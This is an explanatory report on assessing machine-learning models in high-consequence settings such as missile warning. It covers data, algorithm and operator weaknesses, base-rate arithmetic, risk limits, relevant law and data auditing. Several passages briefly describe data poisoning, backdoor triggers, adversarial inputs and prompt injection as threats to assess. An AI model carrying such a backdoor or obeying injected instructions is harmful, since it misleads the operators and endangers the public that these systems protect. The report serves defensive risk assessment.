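# Assessing Machine Learning in High-Consequence Systems: Weaknesses in Data, Algorithms and Human Operators

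## How a learned model enters a high-consequence decision, and where it can fail

A high-consequence system is one in which a single wrong decision can kill many people or do other severe, irreversible harm. Examples include missile-warning networks, nuclear reactors and airliners. The Sandia National Laboratories literature review *Application of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning to Operations Research* (McKenzie, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any system whose errors can significantly harm safety, security or critical operations. Its main example is the self-driving car.

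Engineers have made some high-consequence systems extremely reliable. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) estimates that, at the 2022 accident rate, a person who took one commercial jet flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. Engineers achieved this largely by specifying what every component must do and then checking that it did so, a practice that machine learning departs from.

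In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. If a heat alarm should sound at 70 degrees, a programmer types in the 70, and an inspector can later find the number, ask why it isn't 60, and test the alarm at 69 and 71. In machine learning, developers collect examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts a general-purpose mathematical model until its answers roughly match the examples. The method is attractive because the finished model can handle cases that no programmer thought of. But as the National Academies committee points out, the training examples take the place of the written specification. Any gap in the examples is therefore a gap in the specification, and an inspector can't find it by reading a written rule.

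The best image classifier the committee cites correctly labels 97.0 percent of pictures on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. A common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose because safety standards usually count failures per hour of operation, not per picture. The committee concludes that existing learning methods alone cannot close the gap, so engineers have to make the whole system safer than the model within it, for instance by adding extra sensors or a mechanism that detects faults.

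### One output, from recording to action

Suppose the infrared and radar sensors in a country's warning system register 10,000 events a year, about one every 53 minutes. A model screens each event for signs of attack and sends an alarm to a duty officer when the signs are strong enough. Almost every event is harmless, and in most years all of them are. The duty officer is the system's operator, the person who receives a model's output and acts on it, checks it or passes it on.

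The system is fictional, but its workload is realistic. According to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, an entry in the missile database of the think tank CSIS, American warning satellites supply data on thousands of non-missile events every year, including explosions, fires and plane crashes. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance lists a January 2024 Defense News story about machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing to help the US Space Force sort missile data.

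If a refinery catches fire at night and a satellite registers a bright, fast-growing source of heat, how the model classifies it depends on training data prepared years earlier. These data are recordings of past events, which analysts labelled with the answer the model should learn to give, such as "fire", "aircraft" or "missile launch". Very few recordings of real attacks exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, treats this scarcity as the central problem with training data in its field. Crises and wars are rare and seldom resemble one another, so most of the available data come from peacetime. The warning system's developers would have to make up for the missing data with test launches and simulations.

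Some models need no labels. *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020), an Idaho National Laboratory report on nuclear security, describes perimeter alarms that work this way. Developers train the model on sensor readings from normal operations, including known oddities such as bad weather, and the alarm sounds when readings depart from that pattern. For these alarms, choosing which months to record matters as much as labelling does for models that need labels.

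During training, a program runs each recording through the model, compares the answer with the label and computes a penalty for the mistakes, called the loss. It then changes the model's parameters, which are numbers and may run to billions, to reduce the loss, and repeats the process. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the average of ℓ(f(x, θ), y) small, where x is a recording, y is its label, f(x, θ) is the model's answer and ℓ is the penalty. The loss seldom reaches zero, and even zero would guarantee nothing about the model's answers on new recordings, because the theorems that bound future errors rest on assumptions that fail in practice, as the National Academies committee notes.

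The developers therefore test the model on validation data, which they kept out of training. This test misleads them if the validation data do not resemble what the sensors later pick up. Then somebody chooses an alarm threshold, and the model goes into service as a large file of numbers with software to run it. An engineer can open the file but cannot tell from it which kinds of fire were missing from the archive.

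On the night of the refinery fire, the model turns the live recording into a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold is 0.80, so an alarm appears on the duty officer's screen. The score looks like a probability of attack but may not be one. The officer compares the alarm with the radar picture, phones a second site, and either dismisses the alarm or reports it up the chain of command. Some weeks later, the developers may add the recording to the training data with the officer's verdict as its label, so the verdict can affect how the model scores future recordings.

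### Data, algorithm, operator

Weaknesses can enter this chain through the data, the algorithm (here, the learned model itself) or the operator. Each can go wrong by accident or through someone's deliberate action.

| | Accident | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Analysts labelled some gas flares as launches, or the archive has no recordings from a new industrial district | Someone with access to the archive alters recordings or labels to change what the model learns (data poisoning) |
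| Algorithm | The model gives a high attack score to a kind of fire that was absent from its training data | Someone plants hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular cue (a backdoor), or disguises a live signal so that the model errs (an adversarial input) |
| Operator | The officer trusts the score and skips the radar check, or has seen so many false alarms that a true one gets the same treatment | An attacker sets off many alarms to bury the one that matters, or recruits the officer |

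An accident and an attack can look identical on the officer's screen, but past records are more useful for assessing the risk of accidents. A few years of records give some idea of how often accidental errors occur, at least the common ones. An attacker chooses when to act, so a record without attacks is weak evidence about next year. Eggers and Sample found no studies that ranked the cyber risk to AI data and models. In 2020 they judged that such attacks were possible but much less likely than simpler cyber or physical ones. They expected attacks on AI to become more frequent as nuclear sites adopted more of it, within three to ten years, a period that includes 2026.

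The rows of the table can overlap. The National Academies committee reproduces a well-known case in which an image-recognition network called AlexNet classified a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after someone altered the image too slightly for the eye to detect. The committee lists this among the inherent weaknesses of learned models, while Eggers and Sample classify the same kind of attack as a data weakness because the attacker alters an input. Both classifications are defensible, but it makes more sense for an assessor to treat the attack as an algorithm weakness, because testing the model might reveal it and auditing the training archive would not.

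Backdoors cause similar problems. In one example from Eggers and Sample, a face-recognition system works correctly on nearly everyone but identifies an intruder as an employee if the intruder has an unobtrusive sticker on their face. They describe this as tampering with the model, but an attacker can get the same effect by poisoning the training data, so finding a backdoor does not show how it got there.

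### How published assessments divide the problem

The division into data, algorithm and operator has no single author. McKenzie and colleagues come close to it when they name data integrity, model transparency and human oversight as the persistent difficulties. Most other assessors divided the subject to suit their own work.

Eggers and Sample wrote for people who protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. They have categories for weaknesses in data and in models, but none for the operator. They discuss people mainly as a way into the system, listing insiders as one of five routes alongside wired networks, wireless links, portable media and the supply chain. Yet one of their scenarios depends on the guard at the alarm screen, where a corrupted detection system raises so many alerts that nobody picks out the real intrusion.

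McDonnell and colleagues started from a different question, namely how AI could make nuclear escalation, or the failure of a nuclear mission, more likely. They put data and algorithm together under technical challenges, with five entries:

- the performance of individual AI systems
- interactions between AI systems
- training data
- the match between tool and task
- adversary action

Two categories concern people. The first, human factors, covers trust in AI, skill in using it, the erosion of operators' own skills, and shorter decision times. The second, called leader calculus, covers what national leaders believe about the military balance once AI has made it harder to judge.

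In one example, a leader asks an AI system whether the evidence suggests that a nuclear attack is "likely". The system answers yes because it counts any probability above 50 percent as likely, but the leader takes the word to mean a higher probability than that. This misunderstanding could happen even if the data and the model were both sound, so an assessment would catch it only by also examining how people interpret the system's answers.

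Another of their examples doesn't fit neatly into any one category. A headquarters loses contact with several early-warning sensors, which could mean a technical fault or an attack, and an AI system flags the silence as a probable attack. The training data may have held too few broken links, the model may have generalised badly, or the leader who escalates perhaps should have asked for confirmation. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that their categories can reinforce one another. They drew on existing literature and two day-long workshops with experts, so their scheme lists plausible mechanisms without showing how often each occurs. They also list ways in which AI could lower nuclear risk, for example by giving leaders more time to decide. Their description of AI systems as narrow and brittle is now dated. They noted that it might lose force if researchers built more flexible systems,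 and researchers since have.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed breakdown. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI, the kind of model that produces text or images. These cover each component, from training data and tokenization (splitting text into units that a model can process) through the model's internal layers to its user interfaces. The paper ranks training data as the greatest overall risk, because poisoned or unverified data can embed a weakness that persists across deployments. It also highlights the places where a model takes in text during use. An attacker can exploit these through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them.

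According to Alhajjar and colleagues, many of the 31 weaknesses can only be partly patched. A conventional software flaw is usually a specific mistake in the code that a programmer can correct. These weaknesses come from the learning process, so the team recommends managing them from outside, through checks on provenance (the record of where data came from and who has changed them), monitoring, and limits on what the system may do.

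The ranking applies only partly to the warning system. Developers of generative models draw much of their training data from the open web, where anyone can publish. The warning model learned from a closed military archive that few people could access, which makes poisoning harder, though an insider could still do it. But the archive contains almost no attacks for the model to learn from. Data may well rank first there too, but more because of what the archive lacks than because of anything an enemy put in it.

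Government agencies have not settled on a scheme either. In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partners. The guidance has a table of ten risks for industrial control systems, with separate entries for data quality, model drift, the mental load that false alarms put on operators, and the loss of skill that comes with dependence on AI. Other entries, such as regulatory compliance and the complexity of the combined system, belong to none of the three parts. In April 2026 the US standards institute NIST was only beginning to develop a risk profile for AI in critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in a two-page concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

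### What the division is good for, and what it fits badly

The three headings are useful in practice because each calls for different evidence and usually for different people. A records specialist can audit the warning system's archive without running the model. Engineers can test the model without an officer present, and psychologists can observe how officers respond to simulated alarms that don't come from the model. A security team that worked only from Eggers and Sample's data and model headings would do the first two jobs but might never do the third. It could then miss automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, which can undo good results from the first two.

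A thief who copies the warning model changes no part of the chain from archive to model to officer. But the thief can then study in private which signals the model misses, and Eggers and Sample warn that leaked details of a model help attackers develop poisoning and evasion attacks. *Picking AI's Brain* counts 38 ways to steal a model, in nine categories. It is a digest by the law firm Hogan Lovells of a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights (the learned parameters).

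Hardware and ordinary software have no obvious place either. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) covers them alongside models and data, and cautions that an attacker who already has access to the computers will often find a conventional cyber attack on the AI component more practical than crafting inputs to fool the model. For example, the attacker could switch off the alarm display.

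Organisations cause failures too. The organisation bought the warning model, set the threshold at 0.80 and put a single officer on the night shift. If that officer misses an alarm, an investigator could attribute the failure to operator error and overlook all three decisions.

McDonnell and colleagues class the compression of decision time as a human factor, although it can do damage even when no one makes a mistake. They cite the historian Edward Kaplan on how the change from bombers to intercontinental missiles cut the time between learning of an attack and having to respond from several hours to roughly 20 minutes. Faster weapons and faster AI on the other side could cut it again. An officer who has 20 minutes to phone the second site probably couldn't do so in two, which would make the same model more dangerous at the same error rate. The time available, and what happens once the officer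 passes on an alarm, depend on the decision the model supports. An assessor has to establish both before any test result means much.

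## Defining the decision and the risk that can be tolerated

An assessment begins with a written record of the decision, before anyone audits the training archive or tests the model. For the fictional warning system, the record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the decision? | The duty officer dismisses an alarm or reports it up the chain of command |
| What is the worst result of a false alarm? | National leaders order a nuclear strike in reply to an attack that is not happening |
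| What is the worst result of a miss? | Leaders get no satellite warning of a real attack and lose the time to respond or to shelter people |
| How much time is there? | About 20 minutes for the whole chain, of which the officer has five |
| Can anyone undo the action? | The officer can withdraw a report, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile |
| What other evidence exists? | The radar picture and a phone call to a second site |
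| How much weight does the model's output carry? | The officer checks only the events that the model flags |

The first row needs to be specific, because "AI in early warning" would describe a dozen systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, recommends naming the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. The participants distinguished eight uses of AI in nuclear forces, from maintenance to directing the weapons, and thought the risks varied greatly among them. If engineers used the warning model only to spot failing satellite sensors, nearly every row of its record would be different.

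The roundtable report also warns of function creep, in which a tool introduced for a support job is gradually given a more dangerous one. Suppose that after two uneventful years a commander has the model's alarms sent straight to the national leadership's screens. The model hasn't changed, but the officer no longer spends five minutes checking each alarm first. The report recommends a new review, new tests and new authorisation before any such change.

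An assessor also has to find out who else receives the output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence in front of them, because AI can enter through conventional sensors and analysis tools outside the nuclear system. He also points out that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate in one crisis but only minutes in another, if they plan to launch before incoming missiles land. It is safest to record the shortest plausible decision time.

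### System influence and decision consequence

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, condense much of this record into two scales, system influence and decision consequence. They credit the approach to a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices and to 2025 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. System influence is the weight given to the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the potential impact of a wrong decision based on that output. Assessors rate it by how severe the harm could be, how probable it is, and whether someone would detect the error in time.

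The two ratings together give a level of risk:

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

A program that books clinic appointments has medium influence and low consequence in their scheme, so it can run by itself while staff watch for anomalies. A model that predicts which students will drop out has high influence and medium consequence, so a teacher or counsellor should review each prediction before acting on it. Automated loan approval rates high on both scales, so they want a loan officer to make the final decision and be able to pause the system.

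The consequence is high for the warning system, but the model's influence depends on the type of error. When an alarm appears, the officer can check it against other evidence, so the influence is medium and the risk is medium-high. When the model scores a real launch below 0.80, no alarm appears and the officer has no reason to phone anyone, so the influence and the risk are both high. An assessor who asked officers only how they handle alarms would rate the risk as only medium-high.

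The grid is too coarse to be much use for assessing a high-consequence system. A wrongly refused loan and a mistaken nuclear strike both fall in its right-hand column, and a tool with little influence on a nuclear launch gets the same "medium" rating as a tool with a lot of influence on appointment scheduling. The grid is more useful for deciding which of a large number of systems need a full assessment.

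Time has no scale of its own either, which is a problem when Kandikatla and Radeljić match risk levels to forms of oversight. They suggest that a self-driving car should need human confirmation, or be under strict human authority, for safety-critical manoeuvres such as avoiding a collision. But a driver can't approve an emergency stop in the fraction of a second when it would help. They acknowledge that human review can cause dangerous delays in emergencies. An assessor should therefore compare the time any proposed review would take with the time in the record before counting it as a safeguard.

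### How many of the alarms are real

A rating of "high" doesn't tell the officer how likely an alarm is to be real. That depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the events that reach the model are attacks at all. Suppose that one event in a million is an attack. The model raises an alarm for 99 percent of attacks and for 0.1 percent of harmless events. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

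P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00099

or about one real alarm in 1,000. Whole numbers make the reason easier to see. At 10,000 events a year, the system registers a million events in a century. One of them is an attack, which the model will probably catch. The other 999,999 are harmless, but 0.1 percent of them, about 1,000, set off an alarm anyway. In a single year that makes about 10 false alarms, or one every five weeks.

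Although this model classifies 99.9 percent of events correctly, about 99.9 percent of its alarms are false. A supplier's brochure would probably include only the first figure. The refinery fire's score of 0.83 looks less convincing given that the average alarm has about a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

Even if the model caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from one in 1,011 to one in 1,001. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to about one in 100 and leave one false alarm a year. The developers could try to reach that rate by raising the threshold above 0.80, but the model would then miss more attacks. With so few recordings of real attacks, they would have trouble measuring how many more.

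The least certain number in the calculation is the one-in-a-million chance that an event is an attack. It amounts to one attack a century, which no record can confirm, and it changes with circumstances. In a crisis that made an attack 100 times likelier, about 9 percent of alarms would be real, even with the same model and threshold. If the chance rose to one in 100 per event, about 91 percent of alarms would be real.

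An officer is right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. But if the officer's superiors are wrongly convinced that an attack is coming, the same calculation will lead them to take an alarm set off by a refinery fire as near-proof of an attack. The false-alarm rate could also change, because armies move more equipment and fire more test missiles when tension is high. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation for a range of base rates, including one for a crisis, and report all the results.

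### Putting a number on tolerable risk

Ten false alarms a year could be a nuisance or a grave danger, depending on how often one gets past the later checks. To judge which, somebody has to decide how rare the worst outcome must be. Nuclear power has a long history of such decisions, and *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes applying the same approach to nuclear weapons.

American regulators at first required backup safety features for reactors without explicitly considering how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to estimate those probabilities, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its research into them. By 1986 the Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. A group of 100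 reactors that only just met this benchmark would have one large release every 10,000 years on average.

Such a benchmark lets engineers choose how to meet it. The Commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan propose the same approach for nuclear command systems, with the broad goal that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use. To meet that goal, governments would agree on measurable limits, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year.

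They mainly argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't hold the risk below any particular level. They also expect countries to build AI into their command systems in different ways, and think rules about specific features would soon be out of date. To compare a system with the limit, they would draw event trees, which show the paths from a first error to a disaster, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

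The usual objection is that nobody can measure a risk this small. Experience alone can't establish it, because an observer would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to be 95 percent confident that the chance is less than one in 10 million per year. Analysts have to build the figure from estimates of the parts, which are also uncertain. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

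The learned model adds its own uncertainty. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, found that methods for validating machine-learning systems were under development, and that even robust testing can miss defects between the test cases. Five years later, the Federation of American Scientists roundtable report still described the evaluation of the most advanced AI as a nascent science.

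Saltini and Pan concede much of this. They accept that the techniques deal poorly with human error, organisations and safety culture, so they would keep several layers of safeguards whatever the calculation showed. They also accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk too high. They argue that the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

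That is a good argument against relying on promises, but it doesn't justify the one-in-10-million limit. A government whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 could still claim to have met the limit, which would create the same false sense of security that Saltini and Pan see in human-control pledges. Their broader goal may be easier to test. An assessor can estimate the risk with and without the model, and some of the hardest unknowns, such as how a head of state reacts to a warning, affect both estimates. Comparing the two can therefore show that the model increases the risk even when neither estimate is reliable by itself.

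Suppose the government limits the chance that a false alarm from the fictional system leads to a nuclear launch to one in 100,000 a year. This limit, chosen only for illustration, is 100 times looser than Saltini and Pan's. Over 50 years, a system that only just met it would have about a one-in-2,000 chance of causing a launch. If the system raised 10 false alarms a year, the checks after the alarm could let through no more than one in a million of them.

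The limit on false alarms needs to be paired with a minimum detection rate, here 99 percent. Otherwise the developers could meet the limit by setting the threshold so high that no alarm ever sounded.

An assessor can work out whether a system meets a limit but has no special authority to choose the limit. That choice is political, and officials differ on it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote a January 2026 memo on AI strategy from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who applied that view to missile warning would probably accept a looser limit than Saltini and Pan would.

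### What laws and declarations already require

Governments have said more about human control than about numerical limits on risk. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a document that doesn't mention AI.

Shanahan describes the consensus as encouraging but nonbinding. An early draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that governments must still turn the principle into operational safeguards.

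American law is a little more detailed. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces in full, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of these is "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle covers how a decision is carried out, but the warning model operates before any decision has been made. Congress also urged "particular care" to ensure that AI doesn't put critical strategic assets at greater risk, but the section contains no test, numerical limit or penalty, so a warning system with 10 false alarms a day would not obviously breach it.

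The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the defence act for 2027 went further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. It would also require autonomous weapons and military AI to allow humans to supervise and intervene, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses, which assessors badly need. The legislation was still a bill on 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text.

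Even a complete ban on AI launch decisions would not cover the warning model, because a person makes every decision after the alarm. A system could comply with the ban and still exceed the limit of one in 100,000.

The defence act for 2026 deals with assessment more directly. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must produce a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027, with the level of assessment depending on the risk of each use, and must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A warning model used by a few dozen duty officers would not qualify, however grave its errors. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have few users, and they urge Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

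Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, aimed at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. The act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not cover the warning model. It matters more for medicine and transport, where an assessor has to check which obligations already apply to the system because they take effect in stages. Naming a human overseer may satisfy a rule without showing that the person will catch the model's errors.

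The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a dedicated US framework for AI in nuclear command and stockpile maintenance. Five defence and nuclear bodies would jointly write it, including Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would then apply it. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the digital office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates decisions about the arsenal, because the council lacks AI specialists.

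The framework would cover three kinds of weakness. Evaluators would measure how often a model confabulates, or presents false content as fact, under a wide range of realistic conditions. They would observe how much operators defer to the system when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks on the system and its operators together.

The memo acknowledges that the evaluations need data relevant to actual use, which may be highly secret, so few outsiders could check the results. It also does not specify what result would count as a pass. For the warning system, the limit of one in 100,000 and the 99 percent detection rate would set that standard, provided that the test launches and simulations that the 99 percent is based on are realistic enough.

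## Checking data for errors, gaps and age

The developers of the fictional warning system have to show that it detects 99 percent of attacks, but they can measure that rate only on recordings they already have. If the recordings are faulty, the measured rate may be wrong. Most faults in data come from ordinary work, such as hurried labelling or a list that nobody updated. An assessor should look for these faults before checking whether anyone has poisoned the data.

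### Provenance

An assessor who doesn't know which satellite made a recording, or who labelled it, will struggle with every later check. Smith (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, places this step before anyone touches the system, when assessors generally have only documentation to go on. Smith advises them to note the risks that remain if developers withhold part of it. For each batch of recordings in the warning archive, the documentation should give:

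- the sensor, its software version, the region and the dates
- who labelled the recordings, and what other evidence they saw
- whether each recording is real, simulated or an altered copy of another
- later corrections, and which versions of the model came before them
- what the developers left out, and why

Poor provenance harms a model indirectly, by letting other faults spread. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that developers of tests for language models copy answers from older tests, including the errors. Two test sets that agree may therefore contain the same mistake. Tidy documentation that describes last year's version of the archive is harder to notice than missing records, unless the assessor traces a random sample of recordings back to the sensor logs.

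### Coverage

Next, an assessor can check whether the archive covers the conditions in which the system will work. This involves sorting the recordings by region, season, cloud cover, satellite and type of heat source, then counting how many fall into each combination. Even a million recordings may include no gas flare seen through thin cloud at sunrise. The model will still give such a flare a score, possibly a high one, based on what it learned from other events.

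Gaps in the training data's coverage stay hidden when the test data have the same gaps. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe an autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so probably overstated how well its model worked. They also cite pneumonia models that were trained on one hospital's images and did not generalise to another's, because the hospitals produced images in subtly different ways.

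Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created a gap in the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained several versions on data from 1979 to 2015, and for one version they removed all samples containing a Category 3, 4 or 5 cyclone. By their own account of the work, they then tested that version on 20 Category 5 storms. The study's 2024 preprint reports that all versions forecast global weather about equally well, so the overall score did not reveal the missing storms. But the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. According to the envfluids research group, which ran the study, the model did show some ability to learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another.

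Results from newer models have weakened the broader claim that AI fails on unprecedented weather. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one. These models beat a leading physics-based system on record-breaking heat in every region examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for most of the weather variables it covers. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three such models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that those in operational use improved forecasts in several respects.

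But a local record may have precedents elsewhere in the world, so these results don't show that a model can handle a kind of event without any examples of it. A coverage gap gives an assessor a reason to run a specific test, but it does not prove that the model will fail there.

### Accuracy of labels

Wrong labels in the training data teach the model wrong answers, especially if the same mistake recurs. A network trained for long enough fits the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the usual warning signs then fade, as *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) explains. Wrong labels in the test data cause some of a model's correct answers to be counted as errors.

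Standard test sets contain wrong labels, though researchers long treated them as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged items whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions, and five crowd workers judged each item reviewed. On average, at least 3.3 percent of a set's labels were wrong, with rates from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for quick sketches.

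The first pass over ImageNet, the object-recognition test, found errors in 6 percent of labels, and a closer review by experts suggested nearly 20 percent. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set and put the figure at about 12 percent. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an error. If a picture labelled "desk" also shows a keyboard, Volkov and colleagues accept the label, but Northcutt and colleagues could count it as an error.

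Medical benchmarks can be worse. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), researchers ran an AI auditor five times on a benchmark of medical calculations. It flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6 percent) as suspicious, each in at least four runs. Physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

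Wrong labels can make the worse model look better. Suppose the warning system's developers compare two models on 1,000 recordings. Analysts mislabelled 60 gas flares as missile launches, and the other 940 labels are correct. Model B was trained on labels from the same analysts and learned their mistake, while the simpler model A mostly did not.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 940 correctly labelled recordings | 900 | 910 |
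| Flares it correctly calls flares | 50 | 10 |
| Flares it wrongly calls launches | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy according to the labels | 91 percent | 96 percent |
| True accuracy | 95 percent | 92 percent |

The developers would choose model B, which seems five points better but is really three points worse. Once deployed, it would raise alarms over gas flares. Adding more recordings labelled by the same analysts would not reveal the problem.

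Northcutt and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th, and the one that ranked last rose to first. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3 to 9 percent.

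Images that many models get wrong are a good place to look for labelling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that 66 classifiers all failed on 1,892 ImageNet images. Of those for which relabelling gave a clear answer, 61 percent had wrong labels, compared with 11.1 percent of all images. A developer who builds a "hard" test from the warning model's failures may therefore be collecting the analysts' labelling mistakes.

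Deleting everything the software flags would be a bad remedy, though. Only about half of the items flagged in Northcutt and colleagues' study were mislabeled, and in a warning archive the odd-looking recordings may matter most. Automated checks also miss widespread, consistent mistakes, because the model learns the mistake and predicts it with high confidence. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, encountered this problem, and its label review took seven people about two years.

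AI reviewers don't settle which labels are wrong either. When *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) checked a test of human preferences between chatbot answers, one AI model confirmed 191 label errors, but three models from different companies all agreed on only 38. For the warning archive, it would be safer for analysts to relabel the flagged recordings and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the old labels or the model's scores.

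### Overlap between training and test data

Leakage happens when a model's test score benefits from information that would not be available in real use. In the simplest case, a test recording also appears in the training data, so the model can score well by memorizing it. This inflates the test result but barely changes the model's real ability. Other leaks also harm the model, because it comes to rely on a clue that will be absent later. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it.

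Kapoor and Narayanan's survey gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but the advantage largely disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only known cases, so they don't measure the share of all papers affected.

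The effects of leaks also differ greatly in size. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) introduced leaks one at a time into tests on 2,047 datasets and measured the change in AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Leak | Typical inflation of AUC |
|---|---|
| Using all the data, test data included, to put measurements on a common scale | 0.005 or less |
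| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Mixing old and new data at random when the world is changing | 0.023 |
| Trying several model settings and keeping the best test score | 0.040 |
| Training from ten random starting points and keeping the best test score | 0.045 |
| Training on copies of test cases | Over 0.07 in extreme cases |

The figure for changing data comes from a much smaller group of datasets, and the effect of random starting points disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows. Roth studied tables of data, so the numbers may not carry over to satellite recordings. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a smaller experiment on eight datasets, found that duplicates raised AUC by 0.015 on average, and that using all the data to choose the model's input measurements raised it by 0.019. Roth found the second kind of leak negligible unless a dataset had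 many measurements relative to its number of rows.

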